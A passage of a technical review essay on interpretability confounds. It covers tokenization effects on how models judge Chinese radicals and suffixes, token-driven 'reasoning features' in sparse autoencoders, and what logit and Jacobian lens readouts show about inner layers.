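Two different single-token characters have no token in common, so the token cue disappears. Haslett compared these characters with others that the tokenizer splits into three single-byte tokens. When two characters had the same radical, GPT-4's average probability of correctly answering "Yes" was 98.6% for three-token characters and 21.9% for single-token ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 99.9% and 43.2%, although only 17 of its three-token pairs had matching radicals. The odd-one-out task gave a similar result. The single-token characters were more common on average, so familiarity should have helped the models with them.

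Haslett concludes that longer tokens hide useful information about a character's form, which seems right. But the high scores on three-token characters don't show that the models knew those radicals better, because nearly all three-token characters with the same radical also share their first byte, and therefore their first token. Haslett could not separate the shared radical from the shared token here, and regards the shared bytes as part of the benefit of short tokens. For measuring what a model knows about radicals, the shared bytes are a confound, so the single-token scores are the better guide.

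Another odd-one-out experiment tested word endings in twelve European languages. In a French example, all five verbs end in the suffix "-ons". GPT-4's tokenizer makes the suffix a separate token in "portons", "sortons", "perdons" and "nichons", but puts it inside the longer token `rons` in "entrons". In an English example, "whimpering" ends in the token `pering`, while the other four words end in the token `ing`.

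When the fifth word ended in the same token as the others, the models picked it about 20% of the time, as expected by chance. When it had the same suffix inside a different token, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked it 34% of the time and Llama 3.1 picked it 26% of the time. When it had a different suffix, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked it over 90% of the time and Llama 3.1 about 60%. The models' choices therefore depended mostly on the suffix and less on the token.

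The token effect was significant for English in all three models, but in Llama 3.1 it was not significant for five of the twelve languages. This experiment also lacks one combination from the Chinese design, a word with the same final token but a different suffix.

### From answers to activations

The experiments measured only answers, so they do not directly test Haslett's interpretation that tokens corrupt a model's representations of meaning. A token might affect how the model compares two characters without changing how it represents either one. Haslett also leaves open whether shared tokens affect the answers while the model is running or whether they gave the characters similar learned meanings during training. All the items were isolated characters or words, and the effect would probably be weaker in full sentences.

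In *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, Haslett, Chan and Hsiao (2025) looked at activations as well as answers. They measured how similar the activations were for pairs of words in 17 languages, using the twelfth layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. These similarities had a correlation of 0.26 with FastText's similarities for pairs that didn't share a token, but only 0.14 for pairs that did. Unrelated words that shared a token tended to have similar activations.

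Some of this effect is inevitable because their measure averages over every token in both words, including the two copies of the shared token. A token's identity can persist in the residual stream through many layers, which keeps those copies similar. Comparing the words at their last tokens would better reflect the meaning of each whole word.

The same study found that people recognised a word faster after reading another that ended in the same token, and the letters the words shared did not fully explain the advantage. Tokens, or something they coincide with, therefore matter to human readers too, so a token effect in a model does not always mean that the model processes words differently from people.

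Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, applied the crossed design inside models, with whole words in place of tokens. They compared activations in the MLP layers for the same word in different senses, such as a river "bank" and a financial "bank", and for different words with the same meaning. Their measure is

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{m_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - m_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{m_{\text{both same}} - m_{\text{both different}}},$$

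where each $m$ is an average similarity. The numerator is the same difference between conflicting cases as in Haslett's design, and a positive value means that the word's form counts for more than its meaning. It was positive in all nine models they tested, at 0.45 for Llama 2 70B. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 over the layers, so the effect of form weakened with depth but did not disappear.

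Ait Hou and Hwa's own control doesn't support their claim that the models do more than inherit this effect from their input embeddings. They say the value inside the model should exceed the value for the embeddings, which was between 0.71 and 0.88, but in GPT-2 it was lower at most depths.

### Newer models and tokenizers

GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are no longer current, and newer tokenizers split far fewer Chinese characters. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B's tokenizer encodes 99.4% of Chinese characters without splitting them into bytes. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) attributes 82–86% of byte-level splits in Chinese text to rare characters that have no token of their own. The confound Haslett found in Chinese should therefore affect fewer characters now, while the problem with single-token characters should affect more.

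Zhang and colleagues also converted Qwen3.8-27B to read one byte at a time. When the model answered without step-by-step reasoning, its score on their test of Chinese characters rose from 54.4 to 64.0, but it got worse at recalling pronunciations and stroke counts. This fits Haslett's finding that short tokens reveal more of a character's form. However, the conversion included training on a dictionary of 12,126 characters, which may account for some of the gain.

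Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, tested whether models miss hints of meaning that tokens do not capture. They gave five models an Italian word and asked which of two invented words was closer to it in meaning. People's choices agreed with FastText, which uses all of a word's overlapping letter strings, 66% of the time. The models agreed with people 49% to 59% of the time, and only one model did so significantly more often than chance. The researchers suggest that tokenization may be responsible, since GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps the diminutive ending in `mes` + `etta` but splits "silargloipe" into four uninformative pieces. They did not test this by varying the tokens, and the one model above chance was also the only one trained mainly on Italian, so a lack of Italian training text could explain the other models' results equally well.

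Training makes models less sensitive to how text is split. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave OLMo-2 7B the same prompts split into tokens in different ways at successive stages of its training. The differences between the resulting activations shrank in every layer they examined except the last, but did not disappear.

The original ambiguity returns in another form in models that write Chinese characters as bytes. *Beyond Perplexity*, a 2026 study of one such model, reports that the model sometimes wrote a wrong character with a similar radical structure or meaning. The model may have confused two related meanings, or it may have written the first two bytes correctly and missed only the last. An error that kept the radical but changed the first two bytes would favour the first explanation.

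## "Reasoning features" in sparse autoencoders that respond to single words

In Haslett's experiments, a model could seem to have recognised a radical when it had only matched a token. Research on how models reason faces a similar problem with whole words. The words "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" are far more common in the output of models trained to solve problems step by step than in textbook solutions, so an internal pattern that appears whenever a model reasons may be a response to those words. The debate has centred on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into parts that people can try to interpret.

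### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An activation in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is a list of 4,096 numbers, few of which have a clear meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned collection. Researchers call each vector, together with its strength in the sum, a feature.

In the notation of Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into feature strengths $f(x)$, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

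$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either off or active with a positive strength. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature contributes. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert_2 .$$

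The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of every active feature, so training favors rebuilding each activation from few features. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy.

Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 features. On average 85 were active at a time, and the rebuilt activations captured 84.2% of the variation in the originals.

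The features come without labels. To name one, researchers usually read the passages on which it is most active and look for what those passages have in common. They call it a "code feature" if the passages are all computer code, and may call it a "reasoning feature" if the passages are all step-by-step solutions, although such solutions also share a vocabulary.

### From reasoning words to reasoning features

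Galichin and colleagues studied a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained further on reasoning text from its larger model, R1. They compared R1's solutions with reference solutions to the same problems and picked ten expressions that R1 used much more often. The extended version of *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025) lists them as "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another".

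Their measure, ReasonScore, ranks features by how much of their activation falls near these expressions, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and favours features that are active around many of the ten. The researchers read examples for the top 200 features and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They believe these 46 are "responsible for the reasoning mechanisms of the model".

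A search that starts from words will find features that respond to those words, whatever else the features do, so the claim depends on two further experiments.

Steering adds a feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes. With the best feature for each test, the model's score rose from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 93.2% to 95.4% on MATH-500, and from 50% to 54% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. One feature also lengthened the reasoning on MATH-500 by 20.5%. However, the AIME gain is only four problems out of 30, and the researchers had chosen nine of the ten tested features because those features raised the MATH-500 score.

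In the other experiment, the researchers looked for the 46 features in SAEs fitted to Llama before and after its reasoning training. In SAEs fitted to the original model, they found close matches for none of the features with ordinary text and for 4% with reasoning text. With the reasoning model and reasoning text, they found matches for 51% to 60%, depending on the order of training. This is better evidence than the steering, because a feature that only detected "wait" should also appear in an SAE for the original model, as long as the text contains "wait". But reasoning training may have shifted the direction for the same word too far to count as a match, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can miss such cases.

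*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) makes a related claim without using an SAE. The researchers had GPT-4o label the sentences in which DeepSeek's models backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested an example. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations at those sentences and subtracted the average over all the text. Adding the resulting vector to the activations made the behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour less common. They concluded that linear directions mediate these behaviours. But if most of the backtracking sentences began with "Wait", the backtracking vector would also contain the effect of that word.

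*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) assumes that each basic reasoning behaviour has its own direction and that an SAE can find it.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff and colleagues tried to keep SAE features from depending on wording by averaging activations over whole sentences and allowing only 5 to 50 features, too few for incidental details of language. They then used the resulting categories to steer models that had no reasoning training. When the reasoning model used for comparison had been trained by reinforcement learning, steering closed about 76% of the gap in test scores between the two models. Particular words may still have contributed to this effect, because the researchers fitted the steering vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next token wherever the two models disagreed, and that token may often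 have been a word such as "wait".

### Choosing the candidates

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set out to test whether such features track reasoning or only the language that goes with it. They require three things of a genuine reasoning feature:

- Reasoning specificity: it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
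- Non-spurious correlation: it stays inactive on non-reasoning text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
- Semantic invariance: its activation stays much the same when someone rewrites the reasoning in other words and keeps the logic.

They looked for candidates by comparing two kinds of text, as much of the earlier work had done. The reasoning text came either from s1K, a set of hard mathematics problems with detailed solutions, or from a collection of general questions answered step by step. The non-reasoning text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. They took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in the passage. Then they computed Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages in units of standard deviation:

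$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. They kept the 100 features with the highest $d$, whose average $d$ ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 depending on the model, layer and dataset. So these features separate the two kinds of text.

The chosen features differ between datasets, however. In six comparisons on Google's Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features chosen with s1K were also among the 100 chosen with the general questions. Features for reasoning in general should have appeared on both lists. The mismatch may arise partly because mathematics and general questions call for different kinds of reasoning, but it is also consistent with many features responding to a dataset's style or subject.

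### Inserting the words elsewhere

Token injection tests whether a feature responds to words alone. For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens in the reasoning text on which it was most active on average. They inserted a few of these into non-reasoning passages and measured how much the feature's activation rose. In the simplest versions, they put three tokens at the start of the passage, scattered them through it, or replaced random words with them. In others, they inserted sequences of two or three tokens, or added the words that usually come before a token. They used eight versions in all and classified each feature by the one with the largest effect.

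An invented example shows the calculation. Suppose a feature's top tokens are "wait", "but" and "let", and its highest activations on five passages are as follows:

| Passage | Original | With the three tokens inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 1 | 3 |
| Match report | 2 | 3 |
| Weather forecast | 0 | 2 |
| Product review | 3 | 5 |
| Travel guide | 4 | 7 |

The averages are 2 and 4, and the sample variances are 2.5 and 4. With groups of equal size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average variance, so

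$$d = \frac{4 - 2}{\sqrt{(2.5 + 4)/2}} = \frac{2}{1.80} \approx 1.11.$$

This is a large effect, but five passages per group are too few to rule out chance ($t \approx 1.75$, $p \approx 0.12$). With 500 per group, the number Ma and colleagues used, the same $d$ would give $t \approx 17.5$, and the feature would count as token-driven.

The table lists the classes of candidates and the average share in each class across the 14 main configurations. Each configuration is a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

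| Class | Effect of injection | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d \geq 0.8$, $p < 0.01$ | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | $0.5 \leq d < 0.8$, $p < 0.01$ | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | $0.2 \leq d < 0.5$, $p < 0.05$ | 18% |
| Context-dependent | $d < 0.2$ or $p \geq 0.05$ | 26% |

In each main configuration, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features responded at least weakly to injection. With eight more configurations, which used other models or other ways of ranking the features, the range across all 22 is 43–96%.

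The reported range includes small effects. The share of features with a large effect was 23% to 66% in the main configurations and at most 8% in the older Gemma 2 models. Taking the best of eight versions also inflates $d$ somewhat, although chance alone would rarely produce a value of 0.2 with 500 passages per group. A more serious problem is that none of the eight versions inserts unrelated tokens. Any odd string of words might affect some features, and the experiment doesn't measure how much of the effect comes from this.

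Injection also didn't always reproduce the activations found on real reasoning. In one configuration of Gemma 3 12B, it raised the median activation from 26.2 to 68.5, compared with 144.2 on reasoning text, so the tokens accounted for little more than a third of the difference in medians. The average rose from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 on reasoning text, but very high values dominate these averages.

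### Counterexamples and paraphrases

A feature that doesn't respond to isolated tokens may still respond to particular phrasing. To check for this, Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of the context-dependent features in each configuration and gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, each feature's top tokens and reasoning passages on which it was active. Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might detect, then wrote non-reasoning passages containing the pattern and paraphrases of the original reasoning without it.

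A non-reasoning passage counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three of each.

None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations met the criteria. Gemini classified all of them as confounds, 236 with high confidence. One feature in Gemma 3 4B, for example, was active on an explanation of how to multiply 63 by 400 in steps, but it was responding to words about handling things one at a time, such as "separately" and "individually". It was strongly active on a passage about packing china that included "I need to wrap the plates separately", and nearly inactive on a paraphrase about multiplication shortcuts that avoided such words.

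Some of the counterexamples are debatable. Working out the order in which to pack china is a kind of planning, which many people would call reasoning. Some paraphrases also removed the reasoning when they changed the wording. For example, another feature was active on a passage in which the writer describes thinking through the state of AI research before answering a question, but not on a paraphrase that simply describes current trends in technology.

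A few exceptions from a model's targeted search show that a feature can be wrong, but they don't show how often it is wrong on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues also don't report testing the procedure on a feature already known to track meaning, so it is hard to say whether any feature could pass.

The paper also includes a small steering experiment with the top three features in one layer of Gemma 3 12B. The AIME score fell from 26.7% to 20.0% with one feature and to 10.0% with another, and did not change with the third. On GPQA Diamond, the score fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with the three features. The abstract calls these changes minimal, but two of the GPQA drops are larger than 17 points. Guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25%, so at 13.6% the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

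Ma and colleagues treat steering as weak evidence that a feature represents reasoning, even when steering raises scores. Amplifying a feature for "wait" could make a model write "wait" and therefore check its work more often, even if the feature represents only the word. They cite Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), who improved benchmark scores by making a model write for longer, partly by adding "Wait" when it was about to stop.

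### Why a sparsity penalty can favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect SAEs to pick out cues. In their simplified model, an activation during reasoning has two parts. One part, such as the effect of the word "wait", is the same every time and lies along a single direction. The other part varies with the content and phrasing and is spread at random over many other directions. The SAE has a feature for each direction, so only the sparsity penalty prevents it from reconstructing the activation exactly.

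If $x_i$ is the size of the activation along direction $i$, the feature strength that minimises the error plus the penalty is

$$z_i = \operatorname{sign}(x_i)\,\max\!\left(|x_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right).$$

In other words, the penalty shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and removes any component smaller than that.

Suppose the cue has size 1 and the varying part has about the same overall size, but is spread over 100 directions, so it is typically about 0.1 in each. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the SAE represents the cue at a strength of 0.75. It keeps a component of the varying part only if that component is larger than 0.25, which is true of about 1 in 80. Measured by squared size, the SAE keeps 56% of the cue and about 0.2% of the varying part. Ma and colleagues prove that the share of the varying part the SAE keeps shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

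This result depends on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If backtracking always added the same vector to the activation, an SAE would retain that vector as easily as it retains the cue. The argument shows how an SAE could miss reasoning that is spread over many directions, but it doesn't establish that reasoning is spread out this way, which is an empirical question. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

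### Features for single tokens

Most of the cues in this dispute are whole words or stock phrases, which would be just as misleading however the tokenizer split them. Tokenization still affects the details, though. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* tracks each of its ten expressions with and without a capital letter and a leading space, because these forms may be different tokens. For "but" and "another", it counts only the capitalised forms, since the lowercase ones mostly occur outside reasoning. A feature could therefore detect the "But" that opens a new line of thought from its token alone.

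*Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2024) argues that many SAE features mostly reflect simple facts about the input, such as which token (a word or word fragment) is present. It proposes giving each token in the vocabulary its own learned vector in the decoder, so that the SAE's features don't need to record the token's identity and can represent whatever else the activation contains.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured how interpretable SAE features look when the underlying model has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For a sample of features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on passages where the feature was active. It then used the description to judge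 whether the tokens marked in other passages were the ones that activated the feature. The better its judgments were, the more interpretable the feature was considered.

For the largest model, scores were similar with trained and random weights. The gap was wider for small models. In another control, the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced the input embedding with a new random vector each time a token occurred, so two occurrences of "wait" had unrelated embeddings. Scores then fell to about chance. A feature can therefore look interpretable without any learned computation, as long as the same token always enters the network as the same vector.

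Heap and colleagues also measured how widely a feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If a share $p_t$ of the total falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and 2 bits for one that responds equally to four. In the trained models, entropy rose in the later layers. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. So SAEs on trained models find features that aren't tied to one token, as the researchers stress, but the usual interpretability score does not distinguish them from single-token features.

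Ma and colleagues took features' dependence on particular tokens into account when they chose which layers to test. In Gemma 3 4B, features in the middle layers depended less on their 30 most activating tokens than features in early or late layers did. Even so, in each main configuration, between 30% and 78% of the candidate reasoning features got more than half of their activation from 30 tokens.

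### Words that do some of the reasoning

Writing words such as "wait" may itself help a model reason. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, preventing the DeepSeek model from writing any of the ten expressions lowered its AIME score from 53.3% to 20.0%, while banning the same number of randomly chosen words lowered it to 48.6%. On GPQA Diamond, its score fell from 50.0% to 41.9%, compared with 48.5% when random words were banned. Each token a model writes depends on the earlier ones, so writing "wait" can lead it to check its last step.

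This shows that the words matter, but not that the features represent anything beyond them. A feature that only made the model write "wait" would also be useful, because the word itself matters. Amplifying a feature while banning the ten expressions would help test this. If scores still rose, the feature would have to do more than promote those words.

Ma and colleagues accept that cues and reasoning are often coupled and that their criteria may be too strict. Their tests don't rule out that a feature responds to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning is spread over so many features that no single one tracks it.

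The claims Ma and colleagues tested were also often narrower than "reasoning". A feature for uncertainty should respond to "perhaps" in a weather forecast, but their criteria would count that response against it. This objection supports the labels Galichin and colleagues gave their features, such as "uncertainty", more than the claim that these features are responsible for the model's reasoning. Ma and colleagues did test the same DeepSeek model with the same SAE. Of the candidate features, 77% responded to injection on one dataset and 59% on the other, and none of the 40 they examined further met the criteria. But they chose candidates by Cohen's $d$ rather than ReasonScore, so the 46 features may not have been among them.

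The injected words could also be a real sign of reasoning. "Wait" in the middle of a recipe suggests that the writer is about to reconsider something, and a genuine feature for reconsidering should respond to it. In the configuration where Ma and colleagues compared the versions, however, putting the tokens at the start of the passage had the largest effect for 69.7% of features. This weakens the explanation, because a "wait" at the start comes before there is anything to reconsider, though the feature may still have reached its highest activation later in the passage, after the opening words had set up an expectation.

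Cues can also be larger than a word or phrase. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an SAE on good and bad reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B, as judged by the reward the model received in training. A small set of features separated the two clearly. But a simple classifier that used weighted word counts instead of activations also separated them fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the length of the text, whether the reasoning section had been closed and whether there was a boxed final answer scored 0.70. Of the good solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. The researchers concluded that the features mostly reflected whether the model had finished its solution.

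## Words read from inner layers: the logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A lens outputs a ranked list of tokens, which does not need labelling as a sparse autoencoder's features do. However, a token can rank high because of the vocabulary or the prompt, even when the model is not using the concept the token names.

### English words in a French-to-Chinese translation

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, asked whether Llama 2 works through English even when neither its input nor its output is English. About 90% of the model's training text was English, and 0.13% was Chinese. The researchers gave it four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word to translate, such as "fleur", for which the correct answer is 花 ("flower"). They applied the logit lens to every layer at the end of the prompt and compared the probabilities of 花 and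 "flower".

In the first half of the layers, neither word had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply and then declined, and the Chinese word overtook it near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English dominated from about layer 41 to 70. The pattern was the same in all three sizes of Llama 2, in Mistral 7B, and in a task where the model filled a gap in a Chinese sentence. The translation prompt contained no English, so it could not have supplied "flower" directly.

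The measurement only works if a token points to one word in one language. Wendler and colleagues therefore chose Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2 and have single-token English translations, which left 139. Other languages were harder. Only 45 of their 104 German words, 31 of 56 French words and 15 of 115 Russian words were single tokens. For a word $w$ in language $\ell$, they added up the probabilities of every token that could begin it:

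$$P(\text{lang}=\ell) = \sum_{t \in \text{Start}(w)} P(x_{n+1} = t).$$

For "flower", the sum includes the probabilities of `f`, `fl` and `flow`, with and without a leading space. This accounts for words that the model would write in pieces, but `f` also begins "fish", so the sum for "flower" can include probability that belongs to other words. If two translations begin with the same token, as French "photographier" and English "photograph" do with `photo`, the measure can't distinguish the languages, so the researchers discarded such words.

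In *I blame the tokenizer*, David Quarel describes further problems he ran into while extending this experiment. French words differ in how many tokens they take, so the last token of the prompt is not always at the same position. Llama 2's tokenizer also silently adds a space before any text it receives, so processing the shared part of the prompts once and then appending the final words separately leaves a stray space at each join. The space sometimes merges with the next word and sometimes becomes its own token, so deleting the first token isn't a reliable fix. Quarel worked around this by putting a particular globe emoji before each final word. The emoji has its own token and never merges with a space, so the program can safely delete both.

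Wendler and colleagues suspected that tokens also affected one of their results. When the model only had to repeat a word, the probability of English still rose before that of German, French or Russian, but Chinese rose alongside English. They suggested that the model goes through English less when a language has tokens for whole words. Their Estonian results count against this, because only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet Estonian overtook English in the middle layers of the repetition task, much as Chinese did.

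They proposed that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts, and that these representations lie closer to English tokens than to Chinese ones. They did not conclude that the model translates into English and then into Chinese. Most of each middle-layer activation lay in directions that barely affect any token's score, so the lens missed much of what the model was computing.

### The Jacobian lens

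The logit lens assumes that the middle layers represent a concept in the same direction as the last layer does. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a lens that drops this assumption. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of the final activation changes when one slightly changes each entry of a middle-layer activation. They averaged this table over 1,000 text samples, over every token position $t$, and over every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

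$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{average}_{\text{texts},\; t,\; t' \ge t}\; \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}, \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, with one row per token, and norm is the same rescaling as in the logit lens. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens.

A toy case shows the difference. Suppose activations have two entries, and the output matrix scores "eight" by the first and "spider" by the second. For a middle-layer activation of $(3, 1)$, the logit lens ranks "eight" first. But if the later layers usually exchange the two entries, then

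$$J_\ell h_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, ranks "spider" first.

Because the average includes later positions, the J-lens favours words that the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point, not only as the next word. Averaging over many texts is meant to remove effects specific to one context.

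Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses on a question about the colour of a planet that the prompt described but did not name. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but gave fragments such as `vah` in earlier ones. The tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final output, gave "red" from the early layers on and mostly skipped "Mars".

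### Exchanging one concept for another

The J-lens also gives each token a direction in every layer, the corresponding row of $W_U J_\ell$. Researchers can use these directions to change an activation as well as to read it. To exchange a source token $s$ for a target token $t$, Gurnee and colleagues put their two vectors side by side in a matrix $V$ and compute

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

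Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The two numbers in $c$ measure how much of each vector the activation contains, and $\sigma$ swaps them, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the readout just before the answer, and when they swapped it for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five answers 88% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this result partly follows from how the J-lens is defined, since it consists of directions that make the model say particular words.

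The control used a separately derived vector for each concept, taken from the model's activations when it is asked to talk about that concept. This vector was split into a part made of J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part had only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder rescaled to the same size.

The other main result concerns concepts the model never says. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and "spider" appears in the readout of the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 prompts of this kind, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the answer changed as predicted in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

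A simpler explanation is that the "spider" vector already partly encodes "8", so swapping it changes the answer directly. If so, swapping "spider" for "ant" should take effect in the same layers as swapping "8" for "6". Swaps of the unspoken concept, such as "spider", typically took effect about 17 percent earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

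The same comparison is evidence against a related explanation raised in an outside review of the work, that "France" and "Paris" might share a general French direction, to which the model separately adds "capital city". The model would then need no intermediate step, and swapping either word should work about equally well. The two swaps did work about equally well on some prompts in a replication with Qwen 3.6 27B, so the evidence for an intermediate step is stronger for the Claude models on average than for any particular prompt.

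Other results are harder to explain this way. Sonnet 4.5 completed a rhyming couplet with "the coming fight", and "fight" was already in the readout at the start of the line. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" suggests that the model chose the earlier word to suit the planned rhyme, although "light" itself may have appeared only because the swap promoted it. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate values 21 and 42 and the answer 49 reached the top of Opus 4.5's readout in the order that the calculation requires.

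### Does the model think in English?

Gurnee and colleagues also asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The model answered 大 ("big"), and the English tokens "big" and "bigger" appeared in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"). The researchers take this as a sign that the model in some sense "thinks in English", in line with what Wendler and colleagues found.

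In *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), He, Shen and colleagues found that the language of a J-lens readout can depend on the text used to compute the average Jacobian. They fitted one lens on English web text and another on Chinese web text, then applied both to the same activations. On a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave 伦敦, the Chinese word for London.

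On Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens for 64% to 100% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language gave different top tokens for only 1% to 10%, so chance differences between samples explain little of the gap. On Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses differed for 51% to 80% of prompts. English and German lenses also often differed, so differences in script can't be the only cause.

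The two top tokens often had something in common. He and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the output matrix. It rewrites the row $w_v$ of token $v$ as an average row $\mu$, a sum of a few shared features $d_i$, and a remainder $r_v$:

$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,d_i + r_v.$$

Each feature then contributes $z_{v,i}\,(\tilde h \cdot d_i)$ to the token's score, where $\tilde h$ is the activation after the lens has transformed it. For "London" and 伦敦, the largest contribution came from the same feature. When the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens, the same feature contributed most to both tokens in 44% of cases on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral. So the two tokens often expressed at least partly the same concept in different languages. The exact percentages depend on the autoencoder, since another training run could divide the same score among different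 features.

Wendler and colleagues' result can't have arisen in this way, because the plain logit lens has no fitting text. It may have another bias, though. A token's score depends on the length of its row as well as on its direction:

$$\text{score}_v = \lVert h \rVert\,\lVert w_v \rVert\,\cos\theta_v.$$

The review of the J-lens work suggests that English tokens may have longer rows, which would move them to the top of the list. It also suggests that "big" and 大 probably have similar directions, so an activation that favours one will tend to favour the other.

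A small difference in row length could change the probabilities a lot. Wendler and colleagues found that, in the largest Llama 2, the rows had an average length of 1.52, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and activations had a length of about 90. As an invented example, suppose the row for "flower" had length 1.6, the row for 花 had length 1.4, and an activation had a cosine of 0.1 with both. The scores would be 14.4 and 12.6, making "flower" about six times as probable ($e^{1.8} \approx 6$). Comparing the real lengths of the two rows would show whether the effect exists.

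Gurnee and colleagues' swap is better evidence than the readout because it shows that the direction labelled "big" affects a Chinese answer. But if "big" and 大 share features, swapping the English words also partly swaps the Chinese ones. The experiments therefore suggest that the middle layers represent the answer's meaning before the model selects a word in the target language, but they do not establish that this representation is in English. Wendler and colleagues' more cautious account fits the later evidence better.

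### Concepts without their own token

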